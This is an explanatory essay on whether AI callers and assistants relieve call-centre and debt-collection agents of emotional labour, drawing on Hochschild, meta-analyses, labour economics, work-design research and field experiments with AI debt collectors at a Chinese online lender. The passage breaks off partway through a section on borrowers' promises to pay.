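# Whether AI removes the emotionally draining parts of call-centre and debt-collection work, and what this does to job quality

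## Emotional labour, job quality and the claim about AI

Call-centre agents handle a company's telephone calls with customers, and often its text chats too. Debt collectors contact people who have fallen behind on a loan, credit card or bill and try to get them to pay. Both jobs have a reputation for wearing people out, and both consist mostly of talk, which software can now produce. Companies have begun to hand some of this work to AI callers and chatbots, and to give their remaining agents AI assistants that suggest what to say next.

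Some people expect AI to take the calls that exhaust call-centre and debt-collection agents, freeing them for better jobs. Others expect it to take the easy calls and leave agents with the angry ones, under closer monitoring than before. The disagreement depends partly on what makes these calls exhausting, which sociologists and psychologists had studied for decades before AI callers became common.

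### A shift on the telephones

Software typically connects an agent to one caller after another. The agent finds the account, follows the employer's script or procedure, settles the matter or passes it on, types a note and takes the next call. Managers commonly set targets for the length of calls or the number completed, so a twenty-minute call counts against the agent even when it is friendly. Agents tend to have little say over whom they talk to, how fast they work or what they may offer. An agent may be unable to refund the charge a caller is shouting about, but still has to stay polite while explaining this.

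Debt collection involves conflict from the start. *Confessions of a Debt Collector*, by Fred Williams, describes a newspaper reporter's three months working at an agency. In the first week, a colleague at the next desk shouted "Stop making excuses!" at a woman who said she did not know the credit card existed. The agency earned 10% to 50% of what it recovered and gave its collectors a cut, so their pay depended on the pressure they could apply.

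Debtors respond to collectors with hostility of their own. *Debt be not loud*, a 2003 Christian Science Monitor article on the trade, quotes a manager as saying that "a lot of negative communication comes back your way". The industry's trade group put staff turnover at 10%, though some agencies reported far more. One agency owner in South Carolina had asked the head trainer to also serve as corporate chaplain. Some of the debtors' hostility exists before the collector speaks. In British polling for the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute's *Debts and despair* (2023), only 27% said that recent contact from their creditor had been helpful. Even among people who received four or fewer letters or emails a month, 47% felt harassed.

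### Flight attendants and bill collectors

In *The Managed Heart*, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild (1983) coined the term "emotional labour" and defined it as "the management of feeling to create a publicly observable facial and bodily display", which the worker sells for a wage. On the telephone, the display is a tone of voice. In Hochschild's account, jobs that call for emotional labour have three features: the worker deals with the public face to face or voice to voice, has to produce some emotional state in the other person, and has an employer who trains and supervises the feeling as well as the task. By this standard, roughly a third of American workers, and half of working women, faced substantial demands for emotional labour in the early 1980s.

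Hochschild built the argument on two jobs at opposite ends of a company's dealings with its customers. Flight attendants deliver the service and have to make passengers feel welcome. At the Delta Airlines training centre, a pilot told recruits that their smile was their biggest asset and that they should "really lay it on". Attendants can meet this demand through surface acting or deep acting. Surface acting means showing an emotion they do not feel, such as smiling at a passenger they are angry with. Deep acting means trying to feel the emotion that the job requires. Delta taught attendants to do this by thinking of the cabin as their own living room and the passengers as guests, or by thinking of a difficult passenger as a child.

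When deep acting worked, attendants took satisfaction in how personal their service had been, and Hochschild did not regard it as the harmful kind of acting. Problems began when airlines sped up the job in the 1970s and each attendant had more passengers to look after. Many still wanted to do deep acting but could not manage it for a cabin of 300 strangers, so they fell back on surface acting and began to worry that they were "phony". Some described going "into robot", a withdrawal that annoyed passengers and so gave the attendants more to defend themselves against. Others could not stop performing after work. One, in her first year at World Airways, came home from long trips exhausted but still giggling and chattering, unable to come down from the cheerfulness she had worked up for the job.

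Bill collectors, by contrast, deal with customers who owe the company money. Delta preferred not to be seen doing this work, so it passed unpaid bills to eight or nine outside agencies. The head of its billing department explained that the agency could then be "the bad guy" and Delta "the nice guy". At the agency Hochschild visited, a new collector received four albums of recorded model calls, a licence form and a bundle of accounts, and was on the telephone within the hour. A card in the window reminded collectors to catch the customer off guard. The employer wanted collectors to be angry, and asked one novice, "Can't you get madder than that?"

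This too was emotional labour, but the collector had to suppress sympathy, while the flight attendant had to work it up. The agency encouraged collectors to do this by thinking of debtors as loafers and cheats. Not all of them believed it. One collector confided that most debtors seemed honest and would pay if they could, and that the boss would fire anyone heard saying so. A collector who thinks this but still barks at a debtor is surface acting, as is an agent who stays sweet with an abusive caller. The collectors generally preferred a "soft" approach, in which they offered the debtor time and the benefit of the doubt in return for cooperation. Pressure for more collections per hour took away the time they could offer.

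Hochschild chose Delta because its demands were unusually high, and the agency had an official policy of open aggression, which more reputable firms avoided. Her observations and interviews show what such jobs can require of people and how the strain arises, but not how common it is.

In a second study of collectors, *Maintaining Norms about Expressed Emotions* (1991), the organisational researcher Robert Sutton closely observed one collection agency and found a more varied approach than plain aggression. The agency hired people who seemed easily roused, trained them to convey urgency with slight irritation, and monitored them to see that they did. It also taught them to be warm with very anxious debtors, calm with angry ones, and more irritated with friendly or indifferent ones, who might feel no hurry to pay. These rules often conflict with what a person would naturally feel, because anger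 provokes anger and it is hard to be sharp with someone pleasant without feeling guilty afterwards. The collectors coped by keeping an emotional distance from debtors and by swearing or joking after hanging up.

Debt settlement companies, which bargain with creditors to reduce what a client owes, value the same agility. Tufail and Polletta (2015) found that these employers praised women for their ability to move between sympathy, neutrality, anger and flirtation when negotiating with collectors by phone. The person shouting at a collector may therefore be a professional negotiator rather than a debtor.

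### Emotional labour and exhaustion

Later researchers wanted to measure what Hochschild had described, but they defined it in different ways. In *Emotional Regulation in the Workplace*, Grandey (2000) noted this disagreement and proposed treating emotional labour as a form of emotion regulation, the psychologist's term for the ways people influence what they feel and show. In this view, deep acting regulates the feeling itself, while surface acting regulates only its expression. This distinction gave researchers something to ask about in questionnaires, and many surveys followed.

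Hülsheger and Schewe (2011), in *On the costs and benefits of emotional labor*, pooled 494 correlations from 95 of these studies. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Surface acting, and the gap between felt and required emotion that usually prompts it, correlated at .39 to .48 with several signs of poor wellbeing, including emotional exhaustion. The range is therefore not an estimate for exhaustion alone. Squaring these figures shows that the measures share about 15% to 23% of their variation. This is a substantial link for a single feature of work, but other factors account for most of the variation in wellbeing.

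In the same analysis, deep acting was only weakly linked to poor wellbeing. It was associated with better emotional performance (.18) and more satisfied customers (.37), whereas surface acting was weakly associated with worse performance. Employers therefore gain little from surface acting, which is the kind linked to worse wellbeing.

Two other meta-analyses agree on the main point. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2012) sorted emotional labour by whether workers' feelings match the emotions they display, and found harm to health, attitudes and performance only where the two conflicted. Humphrey's *Emotional labor and employee outcomes*, which covered a larger set of 175 studies, concluded that emotional labour can harm or benefit employees depending on which kind of acting they do. Mismatch also helps explain why one of Hochschild's collectors said they would rather do eight hours of collecting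 than four of telephone sales. Sales required being nice whatever they felt, and they found it hard to act enthusiastic. The same call can drain one agent and hardly trouble another, which is a problem for any plan to have software remove a fixed set of draining calls.

None of these figures shows that surface acting causes exhaustion. Exhaustion may instead cause surface acting, because feeling real sympathy for the fortieth caller of the day takes effort, and an agent who is already worn out may only be able to sound sympathetic. This explanation fits the flight attendants who fell back on surface acting during the speed-up at least as well.

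A third factor may also cause both the faking and the exhaustion. A day of abusive callers gives an agent more irritation to hide, and would be tiring even if the agent hid none of it. Abraham (1998), in *Emotional Dissonance in Organizations*, examined job autonomy and negative affectivity as other possible sources of the gap between felt and displayed emotion. Negative affectivity is a lasting tendency towards bad moods, which could lead a person to report more faking and more exhaustion in almost any job.

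A worker's status may matter as well. In *Helping Without Caring*, Polletta and Tufail observed and interviewed workers in debt settlement firms and argued that people can deep act when they can claim a role that others respect. Male agents there could say they were educating clients rather than selling to them. If that is right, status affects who has to fake their emotions, and researchers who leave status out of a survey will attribute its effects to the faking.

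Surveys of current staff also miss the people who have already quit, which is a weakness in a trade with high turnover. Hochschild noted that collectors who disliked the work soon left. The harm to workers could therefore be larger than the correlations suggest.

If faking emotions is itself exhausting, using AI to handle the calls that require it should help agents. But if pace and lack of control cause both the faking and the exhaustion, an employer could give every abusive caller to a machine, raise the targets for the remaining calls, and leave agents as tired as before. The correlations fit either explanation. Telling them apart would take a study that changes the work of some agents but not others and then compares the two groups.

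Nearly all of this research concerns speech. *Digital emotional labor*, a qualitative study of service centres, observes that the literature had concentrated on face-to-face and voice contact while customers were moving to text. An agent who types has no tone of voice to control, so the older findings may not fully apply to chat.

### What makes a job better

Less exhaustion would be a gain, but it is only one part of job quality, which means all the features of a job that affect a worker's wellbeing. Researchers group these features in different ways, and the grouping below covers the ones at issue in call centres.

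| Dimension | What it covers for an agent or collector |
|---|---|
| Pay | Wages, bonuses and any share of the money collected |
| Security | The chance of keeping the job and its hours |
| Workload | The number and difficulty of calls, the pace, the breaks |
| Control | Say over wording, pace and what to offer the caller |
| Skill use | How far the job draws on knowledge and judgement, and builds them |
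| Social relations | Treatment by callers, colleagues and managers |
| Prospects | The chance of promotion or of a better job elsewhere |

Exhaustion has no row of its own because it results from these features. It depends most directly on workload, control and social relations. An agent may be less exhausted but have a less secure job.

A reorganisation that removes unwanted tasks can easily improve one dimension of job quality and damage another. In a preface to the 2012 edition of her book, Hochschild described what happened to nurses at Beth Israel Hospital in Boston after a merger. The hospital gave tasks it now classed as menial, such as feeding an elderly patient or helping a patient to the bathroom, to untrained and lower-paid workers. The nurses kept the work that needed their training, which in principle improved their skill use. But the hospital also laid off staff and had the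 remaining nurses "float" between units according to how many beds were full, which left them rushed. Listening to a patient's story did not appear on any chart, so it no longer counted as work. Any gain in skill use came with a heavier workload and worse relations with patients.

### The optimistic claim in four steps

The hope that machines could relieve people of emotional labour predates today's AI. In 2016, years before software could handle an angry telephone call, Slate ran the headline *Should We Outsource Emotional Labor to Robots?* Researchers have since taken up the question. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, which draws on two randomised field experiments with a loan-collection firm, starts from the premise that emotional labour puts "tremendous psychological strain on human employees" and examines whether AI service bots could take it on.

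Stated as a prediction about workers, the optimistic view contains four separate claims:

1. AI can do the draining task.
2. Firms give it that task and not the easy ones.
3. The work left to people is better.
4. People whose work disappears reach better jobs.

Each can fail while the others hold, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Whether AI can do the draining task is a question about performance. Sutton's collectors had to judge a stranger's mood from the voice, choose the emotional display that fitted, and change it when the mood changed. Software has no irritation to suppress, which may be an advantage with a caller who is shouting. Field experiments can test its performance by randomly assigning debtors to an AI caller or a person and comparing what they repay. The loan-collection experiments are of this type, and their main outcome is economic performance. A good result would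 show that the software can collect debts, but not whether any collector's work became easier.

A company usually buys an AI caller to cut the cost of a call or to recover more money, so it does best to automate the calls that the software handles cheaply and well, whether or not they upset anyone. Delta moved the unpleasant calls about its unpaid bills elsewhere, but it did so to protect its name, and the unpleasant work went to other people. Staff turnover gives an employer its own reason to spare its agents, though a weak one where new staff are cheap to hire and train. The agency in Hochschild's study trained collectors in under an hour and made little effort to keep them, so it would have lost little when one quit. A centre that spends months training its agents has much more to gain from relieving them. Comparing a firm's call records from before and after the change would show which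 calls it had moved to the software.

For agents who stay, job quality depends on the mix of routine and difficult calls that still reach them, and on how managers use the time the software saves and the data it produces. There is some reason to doubt that their jobs will improve. *What is AI Doing to Job Quality?* (2026), a book chapter that uses the European Job Quality Index as its framework, concludes that AI often intensifies work, increases surveillance and limits workers' autonomy. That conclusion is about AI at work in general, and call centres could turn out better or worse. A fair test would follow the same agents through the change and measure several dimensions of their jobs, because agents can become less exhausted while also losing pay or control over their work.

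A survey of a firm's remaining agents can't test the claim about people whose work disappears, because it leaves those people out. Testing the claim requires following individuals into their next jobs, or into unemployment, and comparing their pay, hours and conditions with what they had before. High turnover makes this harder. A call centre that loses a large part of its staff every year can shrink quickly without layoffs by not replacing the people who leave, and the workers who would have had those jobs never appear in the firm's records.

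## What theory predicts when AI takes some of the calls

Economists who study automation usually start from the idea that "every job is a bundle of tasks", as Autor and Thompson put it in their essay *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026). A call-centre agent checks callers' identities, explains bills, calms people down, decides whether a complaint has merit and types notes. Software usually takes over only some of these tasks and the agent spends the day on the rest, so the quality of the job afterwards depends on which tasks have gone.

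The task model does not guarantee that AI will take the draining tasks, although people who expect AI to improve the job assume it will. Recent measurements suggest that AI has no particular tendency to take the work people dislike. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares how exposed occupations are to automation with how satisfying and meaningful their workers find them. The more exposed jobs were the less satisfying ones on estimates from 2013, but this relation had weakened or even reversed on estimates from 2023, which cover generative AI. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, looked at tasks instead of whole jobs and found that the ones workers associate with agency or happiness may be more exposed to AI. Exposure means only that software could do a task or speed it up, so these findings do not show how a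 particular call centre will use it.

An employer may even have a motive to automate the tasks workers enjoy. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Joshua Gans, 2026) models workers who spend extra time on such tasks. In the model, an employer who pays by the hour can set a minimum time for each task but cannot stop workers from exceeding it, and automating the enjoyable task is one way to limit the extra time. An agent who stays on the line longer with friendly callers would be an example, though call centres already limit this with targets for call length.

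### A worked example of the call mix

The numbers in this example are invented and describe only how agents spend their time. A call centre receives 100 calls. Eighty are routine and take five minutes each, for a total of 400 minutes. The other 20 are difficult and take ten minutes each, for a total of 200 minutes. Difficult calls are therefore a fifth of all calls but take up a third of agents' call time. An agent who takes calls as they come through a 400-minute shift spends about 133 minutes on difficult ones.

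Suppose AI takes 60 of the routine calls. The 20 that remain fill 100 minutes and the difficult calls still fill 200, so difficult calls make up two thirds of the work, or 267 minutes of an agent's shift. The centre needs half as many agents. If AI takes ten of the difficult calls instead, the rest fill 100 of the remaining 500 minutes, or 80 minutes of a shift.

| Calls that AI takes | Minutes of work left for agents | Difficult minutes in a 400-minute shift | Agents needed |
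|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 133 | 100% |
| 60 routine | 300 | 267 | 50% |
| 10 difficult | 500 | 80 | 83% |
| 60 routine and 10 difficult | 200 | 200 | 33% |

When AI takes only routine calls, the centre has as much difficult work as before. If half as many agents remain to do it, each does twice as much. The agents who left no longer deal with angry callers, but whether they are better off depends on where they went.

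The last row of the table is a problem for the optimistic view, because the software handles half of all the difficult calls and the remaining agents still have a harder day than before. If AI takes *r* routine calls and *d* difficult ones, difficult calls make up (200 − 10*d*) / (600 − 5*r* − 10*d*) of the remaining time. Four routine calls arrive for each difficult one, and this fraction rises above its original one third whenever AI takes more than four routine calls for each difficult one. A company could therefore show that its software handles angry customers well without having made its agents' work any easier.

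The software may also create difficult calls. If it failed on six of the 60 routine calls, and agents then spent ten minutes on each with an annoyed customer, difficult calls would fill 289 minutes of a shift.

### How customers' emotions affect agents' speed

The example assumes that a difficult call takes twice as long as a routine one. Some of the extra time would come from the problem itself, since a disputed bill takes longer to sort out than a forgotten password. Altman, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2021), in *Do Customer Emotions Affect Agent Speed?*, tried to isolate the extra time that comes from the customer's mood. They call the demands that customers' emotions place on agents "emotional load".

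The study used 141,654 text chats between a transport company's agents and its customers in 2016 and 2017. Complicated cases both annoy customers and take longer, so simply comparing angry customers with calm ones would have been misleading. The researchers compared messages within the same chat, where the agent and the case stay the same, and measured how long the agent took to answer each one. Software scored the emotion in each message from −4 to +4, and a second scoring tool helped correct for errors in the first.

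When a customer's message was one point more negative, the agent took about a fifth longer to reply. Agents wrote only 4.3% more words in reply to negative messages than to neutral ones, so typing explains little of the delay. *Integrating Emotional Load into Service Operations* (Yom-Tov and Rafaeli, 2022) leaves the other causes as an open question. The agent may be choosing words more carefully, searching harder for a solution or recovering from an insult.

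Chats that began with a negative message also needed more exchanges to finish. In the doctoral thesis behind the study, *Emotional Load in Service Systems* (2021), Altman combined the two effects and found that a negative customer took 15.7 minutes of an agent's response time, a neutral one 11.1 and a positive one 7.6. Agents in this centre handled two or three chats at once, so an agent could serve 12.6 neutral customers an hour but only 8.9 negative ones. If the target were set for neutral customers, an agent who received only negative ones would fall almost 30% short while working just as hard. Altman recommends lower targets for teams that get many unhappy customers, such as those that try to stop people from cancelling.

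Slow replies made the customer's next message more negative. Doubling the response time did so by about half a standard deviation in one version of the analysis and by less than a tenth of one in another. An agent who receives more angry customers may slow down and so anger them further. If a centre lets AI take its easy calls but plans its staffing from the old average call length, it will have too few people, and longer waits will make the remaining callers angrier.

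Yom-Tov and Rafaeli want managers to plan for this. Call centres estimate how many staff they need from the "offered load", the rate at which customers arrive multiplied by the average time each one takes. Emotional load is likewise the rate at which emotionally demanding events arrive multiplied by the effort each one requires. In the invented call centre, automating 60 routine calls leaves the emotional load on the whole centre unchanged but doubles it for each agent.

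The study measures how fast agents worked, and slower replies do not prove that agents were more exhausted. Its method also assumes that a case stays equally complex throughout a chat. If a customer became angry because a second problem came up, that problem caused some of the delay. The effect could be larger or take another form on the telephone, where an agent hears the anger and cannot pause for a minute before answering.

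### What could make the remaining calls bearable

An agent with 267 minutes of difficult calls does not necessarily have a worse job than one with 133, since the pace could be slower, for instance. If the centre kept all its agents after AI took the 60 routine calls, each would still spend 133 minutes of a shift on difficult calls, plus 67 on routine ones, and would have 200 minutes for rest, training or preparation. If it kept three quarters of them, each would spend 178 minutes on difficult calls and have 133 minutes free. The more agents the centre keeps, the less it saves on wages, and holding difficult calls at 133 minutes per agent would use up the entire saving.

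Call centres usually avoid paying agents for time when they aren't handling calls. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, describes an operating model built around occupancy, the share of working time agents spend on calls. It argues that a centre that neglects rest and recovery destroys the resource it wants to maximise. Whether an employer agrees will depend on how much it costs to replace its agents.

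More authority to solve problems could help at a lower cost. An agent who can refund a disputed charge may end the argument quickly. Suppose this cut difficult calls from ten minutes to seven. After AI had taken the 60 routine calls, agents would still spend 233 minutes of a shift on difficult ones, and would handle 33 of them instead of 27, because more calls would fill the time saved. More authority would therefore barely change the mix of calls. It helps because a caller who gets the money back has less reason to shout, and the agent no longer has to defend a decision that seems unfair.

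Extra time can also improve the work itself. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay by Gans on the tasks left after automation, describes a "focus mechanism" in which a machine takes over one activity and the worker does the others better by giving them more attention. A radiologist relieved of routine triage can think harder about a diagnosis, and a call-centre agent who no longer handles password resets could read a customer's file before ringing back and stay on the line until the problem was solved. This only works if agents can use the freed time this way instead of having to take the next call immediately.

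Some agents will prefer the harder calls, because resetting passwords all day is dull and a tangled billing error can be absorbing. But difficult calls also include abusive and distressing ones, and enjoying puzzles is little help with those. In another part of Altman's thesis, doctors and nurses named 260 emotionally demanding events at work, but a second group broadly agreed on how demanding the event was in only 53 cases. Aggression from patients or their families was among the events they agreed were highly demanding. If agents are similar, they will disagree about how demanding complex calls are but mostly agree about abusive ones. The effect on agents would then depend heavily on which kind of difficult call AI leaves them, which a count of difficult minutes doesn't show.

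### Extra pay for unpleasant work

Higher pay could also make up for a harder day, and in standard economic theory employers have to offer it. If two jobs required the same skills and paid the same, but one was unpleasant, people would choose the other. The employer with the unpleasant job therefore has to raise its wage until enough people accept. Economists call the difference in pay a compensating wage differential. In theory, agents left with twice as many difficult calls should eventually earn more.

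By the same reasoning, call-centre pay should fall when AI takes the unpleasant calls. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shop pays £12 an hour and a call centre has to pay £13.50 to attract the last agent it needs. That agent would give up £1.50 an hour to avoid the abuse. If AI then takes all the abusive calls, people will work at the call centre for £12, so it can offer new staff less than before or let everyone's pay lag behind prices. Once the wage has fallen to £12, that agent is no better off than before, and a colleague who would have given up only 50p an hour to avoid the abuse is £1 an hour worse off. The employer keeps the saving or passes it on to customers. Agents gain only while their pay stays above the new going rate, perhaps because of a union contract or because employers rarely cut wages outright.

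Agents may not receive such a premium. Glomb, Kammeyer-Mueller and Rotundo, in *Emotional Labor Demands and Compensating Wage Differentials*, compared American occupations using O*NET, a government database of what each occupation involves. More emotional labour went with higher wages in jobs with high cognitive demands, but with lower wages in jobs with low cognitive demands. Scripted call handling looks more like the second kind of job. If so, agents have no premium to lose when AI removes the abuse, but they also cannot count on a pay rise when AI concentrates it. Their pay is more likely to go up if the remaining calls also require more thought.

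Comparing occupations is a weak test of the theory because people choose their jobs. *Occupational Strain, Health, and Compensating Wage Differentials* notes that people who like high-pressure work tend to choose it, which biases estimates of how much extra pay strain brings. David Powell and co-authors instead asked people to choose between hypothetical jobs and checked the answers against actual job choices. They found that working conditions strongly influence which jobs people take. Counting the value of those conditions as part of wages often widened wage inequality. It should have narrowed inequality if bad conditions generally came with extra pay.

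Debt collectors who earn a share of what they recover face a more direct threat. Debtors who forgot a bill and pay when reminded bring in commission for very little effort, and an AI caller can easily handle those reminders. Unless the agency raises its commission rate, a collector who loses those accounts spends more of the day on hostile calls and earns less.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

Pay also depends on how many people can do the work that remains. In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson set out a model in which an occupation's tasks range from inexpert to expert. Workers who can do the expert tasks can also do the inexpert ones, but not the other way round, and everyone in the occupation must do all the tasks that software has not taken over. When software removes inexpert tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify, wages rise and employment falls.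 Removing expert tasks lets more people qualify, which lowers wages and raises employment.

Computers took over routine parts of two American clerical jobs between 1980 and 2018, and pay in the two jobs moved in opposite directions. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Their average pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $13 to $18 an hour, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost the tracking and pricing calculations, which had been the expert part of their job, and kept the counting and stocking. Their pay fell from about $14.30 to $12.40 an hour, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. A one-standard-deviation rise in the expertise an occupation required went with an 18% rise in wages.

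AI could make agents' work either more or less expert. Software that answers balance enquiries and resets passwords removes inexpert tasks and leaves agents with fraud cases and disputed bills, much as accounting software left clerks with the hard reconciliations. An AI assistant that supplies agents with replies removes the need for knowledge that used to take months to acquire. Thompson gave MIT Sloan the example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets set them apart until satellite navigation made it available to everyone. After that, there were many more drivers, on lower wages. If a call centre installs both kinds of software, the effects could offset each other.

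A call can also be draining without requiring expertise. Autor and Thompson judge a task's expertise by how specialised the words in its description are, and they treat work that needs no formal training, such as greeting customers, as generic. An agent needs patience to put up with abuse about a charge they can't change, but doesn't need a qualification that keeps other applicants out. If AI leaves agents with hostile calls that follow a simple script, the expertise model does not predict better pay, however exhausting the calls are.

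The model also assumes that customers want much more of an occupation's output when it becomes cheaper. That is doubtful for call centres. People mostly ring because something has gone wrong, and companies would prefer they did not have to. If the number of calls barely grows, firms will need far fewer agents, and those who remain may struggle to get a pay rise even if their work has become more expert. Autor and Thompson acknowledge a version of this problem when they note that employment in an occupation might fall because demand for its output is saturated rather than because fewer people qualify.

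Employers can also redesign jobs. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), Gans models firms that regroup the remaining tasks after automation, and finds that they may keep a senior job intact while eliminating the less expert job whose tasks have been automated. A call centre might keep its complaints specialists but cut the front-line jobs it used to promote them from.

### A machine that could do the job

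All of these effects follow from AI taking some of the work. In *Replaceable but Employed* (2026), Gans argues that AI can make a job worse without taking any of it. Workers in the model care about producing something useful and about the difference their own performance makes. A machine that could do the task equally well doesn't change how useful the work is, but it reduces the difference the worker makes, because the customer would have got help anyway. This happens even if the employer never switches the machine on.

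Who bears this loss depends on whether wages can adjust. If they adjust freely, the employer has to pay more to fill a job that now means less to people, which can lead it to use the machine instead. If existing contracts fix wages, workers bear the loss, up to the point where the job is no longer worth keeping. An earlier version of the paper adds that a developer could profit by demonstrating its machine in public before selling it, because the demonstration makes the human alternative less attractive. Gans calls the effect a "meaning externality", a loss that the developer imposes on workers without compensating them.

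The argument is a theoretical model, but one experiment comes close to testing its premise. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) showed participants the same piece of creative work but varied whether it was credited to AI. Crediting it to AI modestly reduced how meaningful people found the task and made them 13% less likely to contribute a slogan of their own. Writing a slogan for an experiment is very different from doing a paid job, and seeing work credited to AI is different from knowing that a machine could replace you. Still, the result suggests that people's sense of their own contribution can change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the output.

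How much meaning agents lose would depend on the call. Few people take pride in being needed to read out a balance, but an agent who helps a widow close her husband's account may get less satisfaction from it if they believe software would have done it just as well. The model also allows for a gain, because agents who handle the cases the software could not resolve know that no machine was available to do the same, and may find those calls more meaningful than the old mix. Collectors who privately sympathise with debtors may have little of this meaning to lose.

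### How managers redesign the job

Most of these predictions depend on decisions at the call centre about staffing, targets, refunds and who gets which calls. Researchers in work design, a branch of organisational psychology, study those decisions directly. *The SMART model of work design* (Parker and Knight, 2024) groups the features of a well-designed job under five headings: stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable. Emotional labour comes under "tolerable", alongside workload and conflicting demands. The call-centre examples in this table illustrate how a manager could use the same AI system badly or well.

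| Heading | What it covers | A poor design after AI takes routine calls | A better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety, problem-solving | One hostile call after another | Some routine calls kept for agents |
| Mastery | A clear role, feedback, seeing a task through | Agents pass on each case half-finished | Agents follow a case until it is settled |
| Autonomous | Say over methods, timing and decisions | No power to refund | Refunds up to a set limit |
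| Relational | Support at work, contact with the people helped | No time to talk to a colleague after abuse | A supervisor who steps in |
| Tolerable | Manageable workload, emotional labour and role conflict | Old targets for harder calls | Targets that reflect the call mix |

Jooss, Solnet and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and work design*, applied the model to studies of AI in education, finance, healthcare, hospitality and retail. They started from the principle that organisations always have a choice about how to design work. AI may make some designs more tempting, such as ones that leave workers little discretion, but managers decide whether to adopt them. The studies they reviewed fit this view, because similar technology had different effects in different places. In retail, AI took over finding potential customers, so telemarketing agents could concentrate on making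 sales. In finance, AI let novices take on complex work that had been beyond them but took decisions away from experienced advisers.

The review does not cover call centres as a sector, and many of the selected studies it draws on are vague about what kind of AI they examined. The SMART model also predicts less than the economic ones, because it identifies what would make the job better or worse but gives managers no reason to choose the better design when the worse one is cheaper. If the invented centre reserved 20 routine calls for people, so that AI took 40 instead of 60, each agent would spend 200 minutes of a shift on difficult calls instead of 267, but the centre would need a third more agents. A refund limit or a revised target costs less, and may pay for itself if it settles disputes sooner or keeps trained staff from leaving.

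Jooss and colleagues found that most organisations had not considered redesigning service jobs, and that workers often coped by improvising. Some financial firms had raised their sales targets because they expected AI to make staff more efficient. If a call centre did the same after automating its routine calls, agents would be expected to work faster even though their average call had become longer.

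## Experiments and deployments of AI debt collectors

AI can relieve agents of difficult calls only if it can handle them. Debt collection is a demanding test because the person who answers rarely wants to talk and the caller is asking for money. Field experiments comparing AI callers with human collectors have produced conflicting results. At one lender, the software collected much less than people, while in two other experiments it collected up to 94% more.

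### Scripted callers at a Chinese lender

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied an online lender in China with about 10 million active users. Most of its loans were small and carried interest of about 24% a year, the legal maximum, and the average late payer was 27 years old. The company sent reminders on the first day after a missed payment and began telephoning on the second. It employed more than 2,000 human callers, and in 2018 it added AI callers to cope with the number of cases and save on wages.

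The human callers had templates but did not have to follow them strictly. Part of their pay depended on how much they collected. In the first ten days, a caller who got a borrower to promise payment kept the case and the credit for any repayment until the end of the next day. Recording a false promise cost the caller 300 yuan, out of an average monthly salary of about 5,000.

The AI callers spoke in a synthetic voice that borrowers could easily recognise as not human. They confirmed the borrower's name, stated the debt and usually asked for payment within two hours. The software then sorted the reply into one of seven categories, such as a request for more time or a claim to have paid already, and gave a set response. When one borrower mentioned a typhoon that had left many people stranded, the software answered that the loan's funder was pressing for the money and asked again for payment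 within two hours.

When a borrower yelled or complained about the calls, the software couldn't fit the reply into any of its categories, so it said its closing words and hung up. It therefore never attempted the most draining part of a collector's job. It still spared human collectors some angry calls, because a borrower who shouted on day 2 and paid on day 4 might never speak to one. If the debt was above a certain size and still unpaid on day 6, a human collector had to call.

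The technology in the study is now outdated. The cases entered collection between April 2021 and late 2022, and the repayment records run to December 2023. The last of the six software versions came into use in October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The results show how well scripted callers with artificial voices could collect debts, but they are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

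### How much the AI callers collected

The lender permanently assigned AI callers to nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less in outstanding principal, while people took over larger debts by day 6 at the latest. Someone who owes 299 yuan is much like someone who owes 301, so a sudden difference in repayment at the cutoff is probably due to the caller. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

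The lender also ran a randomised experiment on larger debts. Each month it randomly selected a tenth of the larger debts whose borrowers were late for the second time. AI callers handled half of these cases until people took over on day 6, while people handled the other half throughout. The experiment covered 147,424 debts.

Choi and colleagues measured what share of the overdue amount each group had repaid by a given day, giving slightly less weight to later payments. The table shows how many percentage points less the lender collected when it used AI callers.

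| Days past due | Debts near the 300-yuan cutoff: AI permanently | Larger debts: AI until day 5, then people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 4.6 | 0.7 |

In the randomised experiment, human callers had collected 51% of the overdue money by day 5, while AI callers had collected 39%. Most of this gap closed within days once people took over the AI's cases. For small debts, which people did not take over, the gap kept growing for a month and then narrowed, perhaps because the AI kept calling almost twice a day for a year while the human callers called less often.

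The small-debt figures for the first few days understate the difference between AI and human callers. AI also handled about 80% of the debts just above the cutoff on days 2 and 3, and about 60% on days 4 and 5, so the figures compare a group handled entirely by AI with one handled mostly by AI.

AI callers came closest to human performance with the borrowers who were easiest to collect from. Among small debtors with good credit scores, the long-run gap was about 2 points, and it was larger for those with poor scores. Choi and colleagues suggest that borrowers with good scores mainly need a reminder, while the others need persuading. Using AI on small debts also saves more in wages relative to the amount owed, because a human caller's wages per call are about the same whether the borrower owes 300 yuan or 3,000. With debts weighted by size and callers' pay subtracted, AI eventually did about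 as well as people on small debts but remained worse value on larger ones. This calculation leaves out the cost of recruiting and training people and of developing the software.

The lender therefore had good reason to give AI the simple cases, and it did. This fits the pessimistic prediction about which calls firms automate, although the software of the time could have handled little else.

### Promises to a machine

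A collector's immediate aim is often to get a promise to pay. On the first call that each borrower answered on day 2, 65% of those who spoke to a person promised to pay, compared with 44% of those who spoke to the AI. These rates are not quite comparable, because the software counted only promises to pay that day, while people could also count promises to pay the next day. Borrowers also kept promises to people more often. By the end of the same day, 54% of those who had promised a person had paid something, compared with 34% of those who had promised the AI.

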